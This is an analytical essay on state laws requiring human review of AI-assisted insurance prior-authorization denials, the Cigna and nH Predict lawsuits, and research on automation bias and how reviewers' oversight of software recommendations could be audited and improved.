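MACPAC counted seven states that had passed laws on automation in prior authorization by December 2025, six of which required human review of denials. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven more laws, but the one from Illinois concerns insurers that reduce a doctor's bill by changing its codes. The following table compares the main requirements in eight states.

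| State and start date | Reviewer | Software | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues considers the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; the plan reviews its accuracy periodically | Written policies on AI use, available on request |
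| Illinois, 2025 | A "clinical peer" in the same profession and the same or a similar specialty as those who usually manage the condition | Must use objective, evidence-based criteria that meet accreditation standards | The review program registers with the state every two years |
| Maryland, October 2025 | A health care provider, whose role software may not replace | May not deny, delay or modify care; the insurer reviews its performance at least quarterly | Quarterly reports to the regulator on the use of AI or other software in denials |
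| Texas, plans from 2026 | No new qualifications | May not make a denial "wholly or partly"; the regulator may inspect it at any time | The denial letter gives reasons and criteria but need not mention AI |
| Washington, June 2026 | A licensed professional considers the same three things as in California | May approve requests, but may not be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care | The denial letter gives the reviewer's credentials; large insurers report the share of denials that AI aided |
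| Arizona, July 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial individually, using independent medical judgment | No mention of AI | None on AI |
| Alabama, October 2026 | AI may not make the decision alone | Must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances | Insurers disclose when they use AI in a review |
| Utah, 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on another source | No ban on AI | Insurers tell the state, doctors and patients that they use AI |

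The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0656* sets the Illinois requirements, which LegiScan's *IL HB2472* (2024) summarizes. Requiring a peer from a similar specialty should help with difficult cases, since a spine surgeon is more likely than a pediatrician to notice that an MRI report supports a spine operation, but it does not ensure that the peer looks at the report.

Maryland has the broadest ban. Its code, as published by Counsel Stack, forbids software to deny, delay or modify health care services, and does not limit the ban to decisions about medical necessity. Read literally, this would also prevent an automatic denial for a missing form. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) requires insurers to report whether they used AI, an algorithm or another software tool in making denials. This requirement began with the report due on January 30, 2026, according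 to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*.

California's law could be stricter than the usual rule, because MACPAC reads it as requiring a licensed professional to make final approvals as well as denials. The law's ban on software decisions does not mention approvals, but the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and an approval is arguably such a determination. Washington avoids this ambiguity by expressly allowing algorithms to approve requests.

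Drafts of the Texas law differed in how strictly they limited AI. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* barred AI only as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care. A Senate committee's version of *S.B. No. 815* (2025) would have barred software from suggesting a denial or assisting with one, required a physician in the same or a similar specialty to decide, and required insurers to tell patients how they used AI.

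The Texas Legislature dropped all of these provisions from the final law and instead barred an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly". The removal of the ban on assistance suggests that a language model can legally draft the reasons for a denial if a physician signs them, but a court could decide that the model had partly made the denial.

Arizona's law changed even more. As introduced, *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned using AI to deny a request on medical grounds, but the Arizona Legislature enacted a version that regulates only the medical director's conduct. MACPAC's table of state laws still describes the law as a ban on AI denials. The enacted version has the advantage that it also applies when a medical director relies too heavily on a recommendation from a nurse or an outside company.

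Utah copied Arizona's approach and added a disclosure requirement. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend* (2026) compares Utah's law with other recent ones. Iowa requires the review organization to attest only to the requesting doctor that the reviewer is qualified. Starting in 2027, Georgia will require a clinical peer to participate before AI can issue a denial, and AI may not override the peer's judgment.

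Washington's reports could be the most useful to researchers, because they will give the percentage of each large insurer's denials made with the aid of AI. The first reports were due by October 1, 2026. The percentage will not show how many of the denials were wrong. It will also depend on what each insurer counts as aid, and insurers may differ on whether to count a program that only summarizes the patient's chart.

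### The model bulletin and the insurers' pledge

State insurance commissioners also adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023 through their national association, the NAIC. KFF reports that at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin applies to all types of state-regulated insurance and covers activities from pricing to claims. It directs insurers to keep written policies and controls for their AI systems, and states that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law.

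The bulletin does not itself require that a clinician make the denials. It is mainly useful here because regulators can ask an insurer how it developed, tested and audited a tool, even in a state with no specific law on AI and prior authorization. NAIC is also piloting an evaluation tool to help them do this.

In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review prior-authorization denials that involve clinical issues. KFF describes the pledge as voluntary. It may improve practice where no law requires such review, but patients can rely on it much less than on a statute because insurers can withdraw from it.

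### Who the rules leave out

The largest gap is in employer coverage. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, often hiring an insurer to administer the plan. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally exempts these self-insured plans from state insurance law, and they cover most workers with employer coverage. A worker in California may therefore have none of the protections in California's AI law, even if the insurer administering her plan has to follow that law for other customers.

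ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but federal regulators have not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. The standard still has some force. KFF describes a case, not necessarily involving AI, in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each one. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

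Washington's law does not yet cover Medicaid managed care either, although the legislature stated its intention to add those plans as soon as feasible.

State laws also face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In March 2026, his administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving states' general power to protect consumers and prevent fraud. Republicans in Congress had tried and failed in 2025 to pass a 10-year ban on state AI regulation.

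It is unclear whether Congress would treat these statutes as AI regulation or as ordinary insurance law. Arizona's is probably the safest because it never mentions AI, while Maryland's restrictions on software look more vulnerable. If Congress overrode the state laws, the federal rules for Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care would remain, and patients with state-regulated private insurance would lose the most protection.

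### What counts as review, and when the requirement ends

Most of these laws specify who must review a denial but not how much work the review must involve. A ban on AI as the "sole" basis is especially easy to satisfy, since even a brief look by a physician arguably adds a second basis. Arizona and Utah require independent judgment, which is a better standard but hard to verify from a signature. California and Washington come closest to defining the review, since they list what the reviewer must consider, but neither sets a way to show that the reviewer considered it.

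Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises health plans, reports in *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) that several class actions now raise the question of how much human involvement is "sufficient" under statutes and insurance contracts. A court ruling could define "review" more fully than most legislatures have.

The laws in Arizona, California, Maryland, Texas and Washington also set no accuracy level at which the clinician requirement would loosen, and no date on which it would end. Two sections of Washington's act expire on January 1, 2027, but new versions that keep the requirement replace them the same day.

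MACPAC recommends that policymakers regularly re-evaluate their oversight as the technology changes. It mentions one interviewee's prediction that AI may become faster and more accurate than clinicians at these decisions, but proposes no test for recognizing when that has happened. California, Maryland and Washington already require insurers to review how their tools perform, which could produce some of the necessary evidence. But the insurers do those reviews themselves, and no result automatically changes how much a clinician must check.

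## What separates a real review from a signature

A physician's review of a proposed denial is real if the physician could have discovered that the denial was wrong and was free to reverse it. A signature alone doesn't prove either. An auditor can't observe what the reviewer was thinking, but can check five requirements against the payer's records. The reviewer must have consulted the full record, had enough time, practiced in a relevant specialty, been able to overturn the proposal without penalty, and given a written reason tied to the patient's facts.

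### The conditions and the records that would show them

The payer has to give the reviewer everything the doctor's office sent, and the reviewer has to open the pages that bear on the disputed criterion. Access alone is too weak a test, because an unopened link to the chart would satisfy it. An auditor would need a log of the pages the reviewer opened and a saved copy of any summary the software displayed, to compare with the file. Mello and colleagues would go further and have insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-made summary or recommended denial, since these can suggest an answer before the reviewer has seen the evidence.

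The time a reviewer needs depends on the file. At 250 words a minute, a 20-page chart with 400 words on each page takes 32 minutes to read in full, but a reviewer who needs only the dates of physical therapy might find them in three minutes. Time stamps for opening the file and signing the decision show the longest the reviewer could have spent on it. The actual time may be much shorter, because the file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

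A payer can document a reviewer's specialty with their license, board certification and recent practice. It should record whether the specialty matches the request in each case, because a company could employ two pain specialists and still send most of its requests for spinal injections to a retired pediatrician.

Authority to overturn the software is the hardest condition to verify, since few companies would write down that they punish reviewers for approving care. Performance targets, scorecards, bonus rules and disciplinary files provide indirect evidence. An auditor could also check whether reviewers who often overturn the software get worse ratings, or leave sooner, than their colleagues.

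An adequate written reason for a denial includes the criterion the patient didn't meet, the fact that shows this, and where that fact appears in the record. "The policy requires four weeks of physical therapy, and the therapist's notes from March 2 to March 13 record two" lets the patient's doctor see what to dispute, whereas "Not medically necessary" could go to any patient. Language models can now write specific reasons like the first, so the letter alone doesn't show that the reviewer looked at anything. To show that, the payer would also have to keep the software's draft and the reviewer's changes to it.

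The five conditions test whether anyone was in a position to catch a mistake. A review that meets all of them can still reach the wrong answer, and a denial that nobody examined may be correct.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This is one of the best-known cases of signing without review, though it did not involve AI. It was also retrospective review rather than prior authorization, since the patients had already received the care.

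The system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", compared the codes on each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would cover each test or treatment. It sent mismatches to medical directors, who signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the number of denials also suggests that reviews were very short. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor working full time on nothing else would have had about 10 seconds for each claim. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheet.

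Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system sped up payment for correctly coded claims and did not deny anyone care, because the review came after treatment. It also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

Cigna gave a fuller account in a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), stating that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That list does not mention the patient's chart, so even by Cigna's account the doctors do not seem to have consulted the full record. The time they spent remains in dispute.

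Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims that the company had a right to deny. That may be true of many of them, but a doctor who never opens the file cannot notice the exceptions.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, was one such exception. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor gave a specific reason based on the patient's records, but it was a bad one.

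### Hurried denial before AI

Cigna adopted PxDx more than a decade before the investigation, and Muney said his team had already built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Mello and colleagues likewise note that pressure on reviewers to cut costs and approve less predates AI.

Insurers had a financial reason to automate. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than reviewing it. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the denials were worth issuing only if doctors spent very little time on them.

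AI software that reads charts might make it affordable to review a $350 claim properly, or it might supply a specific-sounding reason for a denial that nobody has examined.

### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern a predictive model called nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 and which also worked for Humana. The model compares a patient who has left the hospital with similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay in a skilled nursing facility and where she will go next. Most of the dispute is about concurrent review, which means deciding when to end coverage for a stay that has already begun. But naviHealth's staff also appear to have used the model in prior authorization until May 2023.

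The plaintiffs allege that the insurers let the tool decide. In the Humana case, they say that naviHealth forces nurses and physicians to follow its predictions, and Fierce Healthcare reports that they also allege employees who missed its targets faced discipline or dismissal. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if the goal applied only to an employee's average, an employee who gave one patient an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays.

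Both insurers deny that the tool makes decisions. In *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says that physicians decide each denial individually, using only Medicare's criteria.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who have had 8 to 12 weeks of training. The company says these directors decide without relying on nH Predict.

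According to the same filing, coordinators also use the tool to help choose when they will next review whether a patient still needs the facility, although UnitedHealth says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgment. If the tool predicts a stay of 17 days, for example, a coordinator might schedule a review for day 15. The physician who then ends coverage may never see the prediction, even though it helped determine when the question of ending coverage came up. To detect this influence, an auditor would need records of how the case reached the physician as well as what the physician read.

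No court has yet decided whose account is right. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, but required the company to hand over the kind of evidence that would show whether reviewers were free to disagree. This includes evaluation, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations. UnitedHealth must also produce its AI review board's documents about the tool, but not the source code.

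### The Senate investigation and the 90% figure

The Minnesota order cites a 2024 investigation by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose majority staff examined how Medicare Advantage insurers denied post-acute care. According to the order, the staff report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurance broker NFP describes the finding more broadly, saying that AI-based software contributed to a surge in denials at the largest insurers.

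The timing suggests that bringing in naviHealth mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the software, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide post-acute care. If the company is right that only physicians deny care, its physicians were denying it more than twice as often as before, for reasons that remain unclear. The increase doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

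*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes online posts claiming that UnitedHealth used an AI with a 90% error rate. The number seems to come from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of appeals against claim denials succeeded. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) also reports this allegation. In the Humana case, the plaintiffs allege a similar success rate and say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra. At those rates, a million denials would lead to 2,000 appeals and 1,800 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 998,000 denials were wrong.

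### Where the lawsuits stand

All three suits are proposed class actions, so a court must certify a class before the plaintiffs can represent other patients. None is close to trial. The dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) for Humana, Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) for UnitedHealth, and the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) for Cigna.

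| Defendant | Remaining claims | Class certification | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA; unfair competition under California law | The parties proposed October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief and January 11, 2027 for Cigna's reply | November 30, 2027, under the schedule in force in August |
| UnitedHealth | Breach of contract; breach of the implied duty of good faith | Plaintiffs' motion due December 31, 2026; UnitedHealth's reply due March 4, 2027 | Ready for trial around December 6, 2027 |
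| Humana | Breach of contract; breach of the implied duty of good faith; unjust enrichment; fraud | Plaintiffs' motion due October 15, 2026; Humana's reply due January 13, 2027 | No date set |

The Cigna case has narrowed the most. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that in March 2025 the judge dismissed the main ERISA claim and agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. A similar suit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

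Humana makes the related argument that nobody used nH Predict for at least one of the people suing it. Patients often can't tell which software handled their case, so payers' logs may determine who can sue as well as who wins.

The UnitedHealth case depends on the company's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The judge dismissed several other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans that did not deliver the promised review. A verdict could therefore settle whether physicians made the decisions without settling how many patients qualified for more care.

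### Four minutes with the extracted passages

Suppose software proposes to deny an epidural injection because the patient had two weeks of physical therapy and the policy requires four. It shows a physician the doctor's order, the MRI report and the therapist's note. The physician reads these, agrees and signs after four minutes without opening the 60-page chart. On page 41, a later visit note records two more weeks of exercises at home, which the policy counts toward the required four.

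The physician did not consult the full record, which alone makes the review inadequate. Even an expert could not have weighed a note they never saw. The review would have been just as poor if page 41 had contained nothing relevant, even though the denial would then have been correct.

The other conditions are less clear. Four minutes is too short to read 60 pages, but it may be long enough to search them for "therapy" and "exercise". An auditor would need the payer's personnel files to check whether the physician had a relevant specialty and could disagree without penalty. The written reason could pass, because a letter citing two weeks of therapy is specific to this patient. The reason is wrong, but her doctor can see the mistake and send page 41.

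Whether the payer has complied with a law requiring human review depends on the state. Crowell & Moring describes Nebraska's law as a ban on denials based solely on AI, and even this brief review would arguably satisfy it. The payer would have more trouble under Arizona's standard of independent judgment, and in California, because the extracts left out part of the history the physician had to consider.

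Indiana has clearer wording for a related problem. In March 2026, its legislature passed a measure that bars insurers from using automation to reduce a bill on grounds of medical necessity unless a person reviews the member's medical record. A physician who had read only three extracts would find it hard to claim to have reviewed the record.

### Review times and override rates

Review times are more useful for choosing cases to audit than as targets for reviewers. Auditors could check, for example, denials that a physician signed faster than anyone could have read the relevant pages. A two-minute minimum would be easy to enforce and would have ended Cigna's batch denials, but it would waste time on files that need 30 seconds, such as duplicate requests, and reviewers could meet it by leaving files open. A required average is even easier to meet. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on half the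 cases and 7 minutes 50 seconds on the rest averages four minutes.

Staffing figures allow a rough check on review time even without logs. If naviHealth's 122 medical directors each spent 30 hours a week on reviews, they could spend 20 minutes on each of about 11,000 cases a week. UnitedHealth has agreed to tell the plaintiffs how many notices ending coverage went out. With those totals and the physicians' working hours, the plaintiffs could estimate the most time physicians could have spent on each case.

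The override rate is the share of the software's proposed denials that reviewers reverse. A low rate may mean the software is good or the reviewers are passive. Suppose two payers each propose 1,000 denials and reviewers at both reverse 20, a rate of 2%. At one payer, only those 20 proposals were wrong, and the reviewers caught them all. At the other, 200 were wrong and the reviewers missed 180. To tell the payers apart, an independent clinician could review a sample of the upheld denials without seeing the earlier decisions. In a sample of 100 from each payer, the clinician should find almost no wrongful denials at the first and about 18 at the second.

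A high override rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be correcting a poor tool or reversing sound proposals. Comparing override rates between reviewers is more informative if the payer assigns similar cases at random. If most physicians reverse one proposal in 20 and one physician reverses one in 500, an auditor should look at that physician's files first. The comparison won't help if all the physicians are equally passive.

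## How an AI recommendation sways the reviewer

Conscientious people also accept wrong advice from machines, so physicians who rarely overturn the software are not necessarily careless or under pressure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own examination of the evidence would show it to be wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

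Anchoring is a related effect, in which people who see a possible answer first tend to stay close to it, even if they then look at the evidence. A medical director who opens a request for a spinal injection and sees "Proposed: deny, two weeks of therapy" may read the chart to confirm those two weeks and not look for more therapy. Anchoring doesn't require a machine, so a nurse's note proposing the same denial could have the same effect.

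Reviewers may also miss errors because errors have become rare. After 200 correct proposals in a row, a physician will expect the next one to be correct too.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people some wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

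More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

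Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Both groups received correct advice on three of the cases. If the errors affected only the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points. The flawed advice swayed physicians even though consulting the AI was optional. About 70% of participants chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

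In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with passages from its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had started with it and the model's answer was wrong.

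The higher average matters most to a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis. But payers employ reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, so the 48 decisions are more relevant to prior authorization than the other 688.

Not every study has found that AI changes doctors' decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared assessments of patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received these assessments from those of doctors who had not, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence about what they did when it was wrong. The doctors could also question and examine the patient, which an insurance reviewer can't.

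### How far the results carry over to insurers

None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, and Mello and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well AI works in insurance. A reviewer's task is also narrower than diagnosis. A chart either records four weeks of therapy or it doesn't, and a physician who finds the right page can tell which without relying on anyone else's judgment.

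Reviewers may have difficulty finding the page in a patient's chart that they need to check an AI recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A 60-page chart takes much longer to check than a one-paragraph case in an experiment. Reviewers may also lack the time, expertise and incentives to question the software, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.

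The reviewer's expertise seems to matter a good deal. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did. One of the researchers said that for a less experienced user, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". A retired pediatrician reviewing spinal injections might respond more like the students than like a specialist.

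People without medical training are even more easily swayed. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment on skin conditions in which a language model's explanations raised lay participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. This is relevant to the clerks who handle requests before a clinician sees them.

The experiments make it likely that software sways insurance reviewers, but they can't show how much. Their advice was also wrong far more often than a payer would probably tolerate, in 30% to 50% of cases in the mammography study and the Pakistani trial.

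### When errors become rare

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection problem. Overseers look for signs that something is wrong and decide whether they are strong enough to act on. Lapses in attention make the signs harder to notice, while overseers' prior beliefs and how serious they think a mistake would be affect how they interpret the signs.

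A standard signal detection model shows why prior beliefs matter so much. Suppose that correct and wrong proposals both show some signs of error, but wrong ones show more on average. The strength of the signs follows a bell curve for each group, and the centers of the curves are d = 2 standard deviations apart. To make as few mistakes as possible, a physician should overturn a proposal when the signs exceed a cutoff of d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d, where p is the share of proposals that are wrong. The cutoff rises as wrong proposals become rarer.

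| Proposed denials that are wrong | Wrong denials the physician catches | Correct denials the physician overturns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

The physician in this example is equally skilled in every row and never gets tired. At a 2% error rate, 20 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong, and the physician catches three or four of them, though a bored physician would catch fewer.

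The result assumes that the physician considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If the physician considers missing a wrongful denial 10 times as bad as overturning a correct one, the catch rate at a 2% error rate rises from 17% to 58%. The physician then catches about 12 of the 20 wrongful denials, but also overturns about 36 correct ones. What a payer tells its reviewers about the relative seriousness of these mistakes therefore affects how vigilant they are.

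The model fits ambiguous files best. If a page plainly shows that the patient meets the criterion, a physician who reads it should approve the request, no matter how reliable the software usually is. The danger in such cases is that physicians stop looking for that page.

A trial of an AI with a much lower error rate gives some reason for optimism. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI whose predictions were wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Using the AI turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in 32 observations, 12 of which met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. If all 12 were among the 120 wrong predictions, the AI misled the pathologists in 10% of the cases where it was wrong, a far better result than in the mammography study. But these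 pathologists were specialists examining the tissue themselves, and they knew they were in a trial.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can sway a reviewer even if it contains no recommendation. In the earlier case, the patient's last two weeks of therapy, done at home, appear only on page 41 of her chart. A language model might write: "MRI shows nerve compression. Patient attended physical therapy from March 2 to March 13." Both sentences are true, but a physician who relies on them will conclude that she falls short of the required four weeks. The physician will also feel that this was an independent judgment, because the software never proposed a denial.

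Omissions like this are common. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians received the complete notes from 25 hospital stays, a machine-written summary of each stay, and 10 sentences per stay that software had flagged as possible omissions. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 flagged sentences as real omissions, or between five and six per summary. Both confirmed 71, or nearly three per summary. A language model had written an explanation of each flagged sentence, and these explanations may have swayed the clinicians.

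The two clinicians disagreed about 70 of the sentences. This isn't surprising, because the importance of an omission depends on what the reader needs to know. Leaving out two weeks of home exercise might not matter in a general summary, but it could determine whether a patient meets a coverage criterion.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem with a summary tool in one multi-hospital health system, and describes it as harder to detect than invented information. A reviewer who suspects that a statement is false can look for its source, but nothing in the summary shows what was left out.

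Reviewers may not realize that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a hidden defect, and many made only generic checks. Programming differs from reading charts, but the result is a reason not to accept a reviewer's assurance that an AI summary was adequate.

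Omissions can come from the doctor's office as well as the payer's software. Stanford Health Policy points out that insurers usually can't open the patient's medical record, so they rely on what the doctor's office sends, often a summary written by staff without clinical training.

### Judging complex requests without the AI's summary

The attestation that Mello and colleagues propose would limit AI to approving straightforward requests and keep both AI summaries and recommended denials out of complex reviews. They consider a thorough human review necessary before any denial, "even if less time is saved". The proposal addresses both anchoring and the omissions in AI summaries, whereas banning only recommendations would not address the omissions.

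The obvious objection to having physicians read the original record is that it takes time. If it adds 20 minutes to each review, 1,000 complex requests would take another 333 hours, or about two months of one physician's full-time work, and patients would wait longer for decisions.

However, summaries may save less time than people expect. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested whether AI summaries helped physicians answer questions about patients' charts and found no statistically significant time savings, although 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would make them faster. Some physicians ignored the summaries after noticing small errors. The test may understate the benefit for doctors, who in practice return to the same chart many times, but an insurance reviewer often reads a chart only once.

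A better objection is that people miss facts in long records too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI's version left out less. A tired physician could easily miss a fact on page 41 that software might find in seconds.

This is a good reason to let software search the record, but not to let it choose what the physician reads first. A physician could read the relevant notes, form a view, and then have the software look for anything that contradicts that view. Until a payer has measured how often its summaries omit a decisive fact, the proposal seems a sensible default for any request that might end in a denial.

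Some details of the proposal would need work. An attestation is only the insurer's word unless logs of what reviewers saw support it. The reviewing physician may also guess the recommendation, because if software approves all the clear cases, physicians see only the files it declined to approve. The insurer could make the recommendation harder to guess by mixing in some files the software would have approved. The proposal also doesn't cover AI in the treating doctor's office, which may have written a persuasive letter in favor of approval.

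### Other designs for the review screen

A payer that wants to keep the software's help could have the physician record a provisional decision before seeing the software's output. This should reduce anchoring, but it won't eliminate deference. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians had all committed to an answer first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the model was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, but neither clearly did better than the AI alone.

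Recording the first decision also lets the payer see when the output changed a physician's mind. The payer could then let physicians switch freely from denial to approval, but require a second physician's agreement to switch from approval to denial. The software could still help patients whose evidence the physician had overlooked, but a wrong recommendation to deny could overturn an approval only if two physicians accepted it. This would mean more work and probably a few more wrongful approvals.

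Links from each statement to its source passage let a reviewer check for invented facts, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues examined decisions in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their answer may have rated the citations more generously.

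A link also doesn't reveal what was left out. The statement about therapy in March could link to the therapist's notes, and the notes would support it, even if other relevant facts were missing. Other kinds of explanation have also had mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

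Showing the case for approval beside the case for denial is a more promising way to catch omissions, because the software has to search for evidence that would satisfy the criterion. One column would list the two weeks in the therapist's notes, and the other would list the home exercise on page 41. But if the software misread page 41, neither column would include it. A balanced layout might also make a hopeless request look arguable. None of the trials above tested this design on real reviewers, and these risks are reasons to do so before relying on it.

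Warnings about individual recommendations have some experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks. For this group, each recommendation came with a traffic light and a numerical rating, both based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone.

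The gain is worth having, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A traffic light could also backfire. If all three models are given the same incomplete extract, they may all rate the denial as correct, and a green light would then discourage the physician from opening the chart.

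### Planted test cases

A payer can test how well its reviewers resist wrong advice by planting files with known answers among the real ones. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. For prior authorization, clinicians would prepare a realistic file for a patient who qualifies, bury the decisive evidence where it might appear in practice, and attach a proposed denial that the reviewer should overturn.

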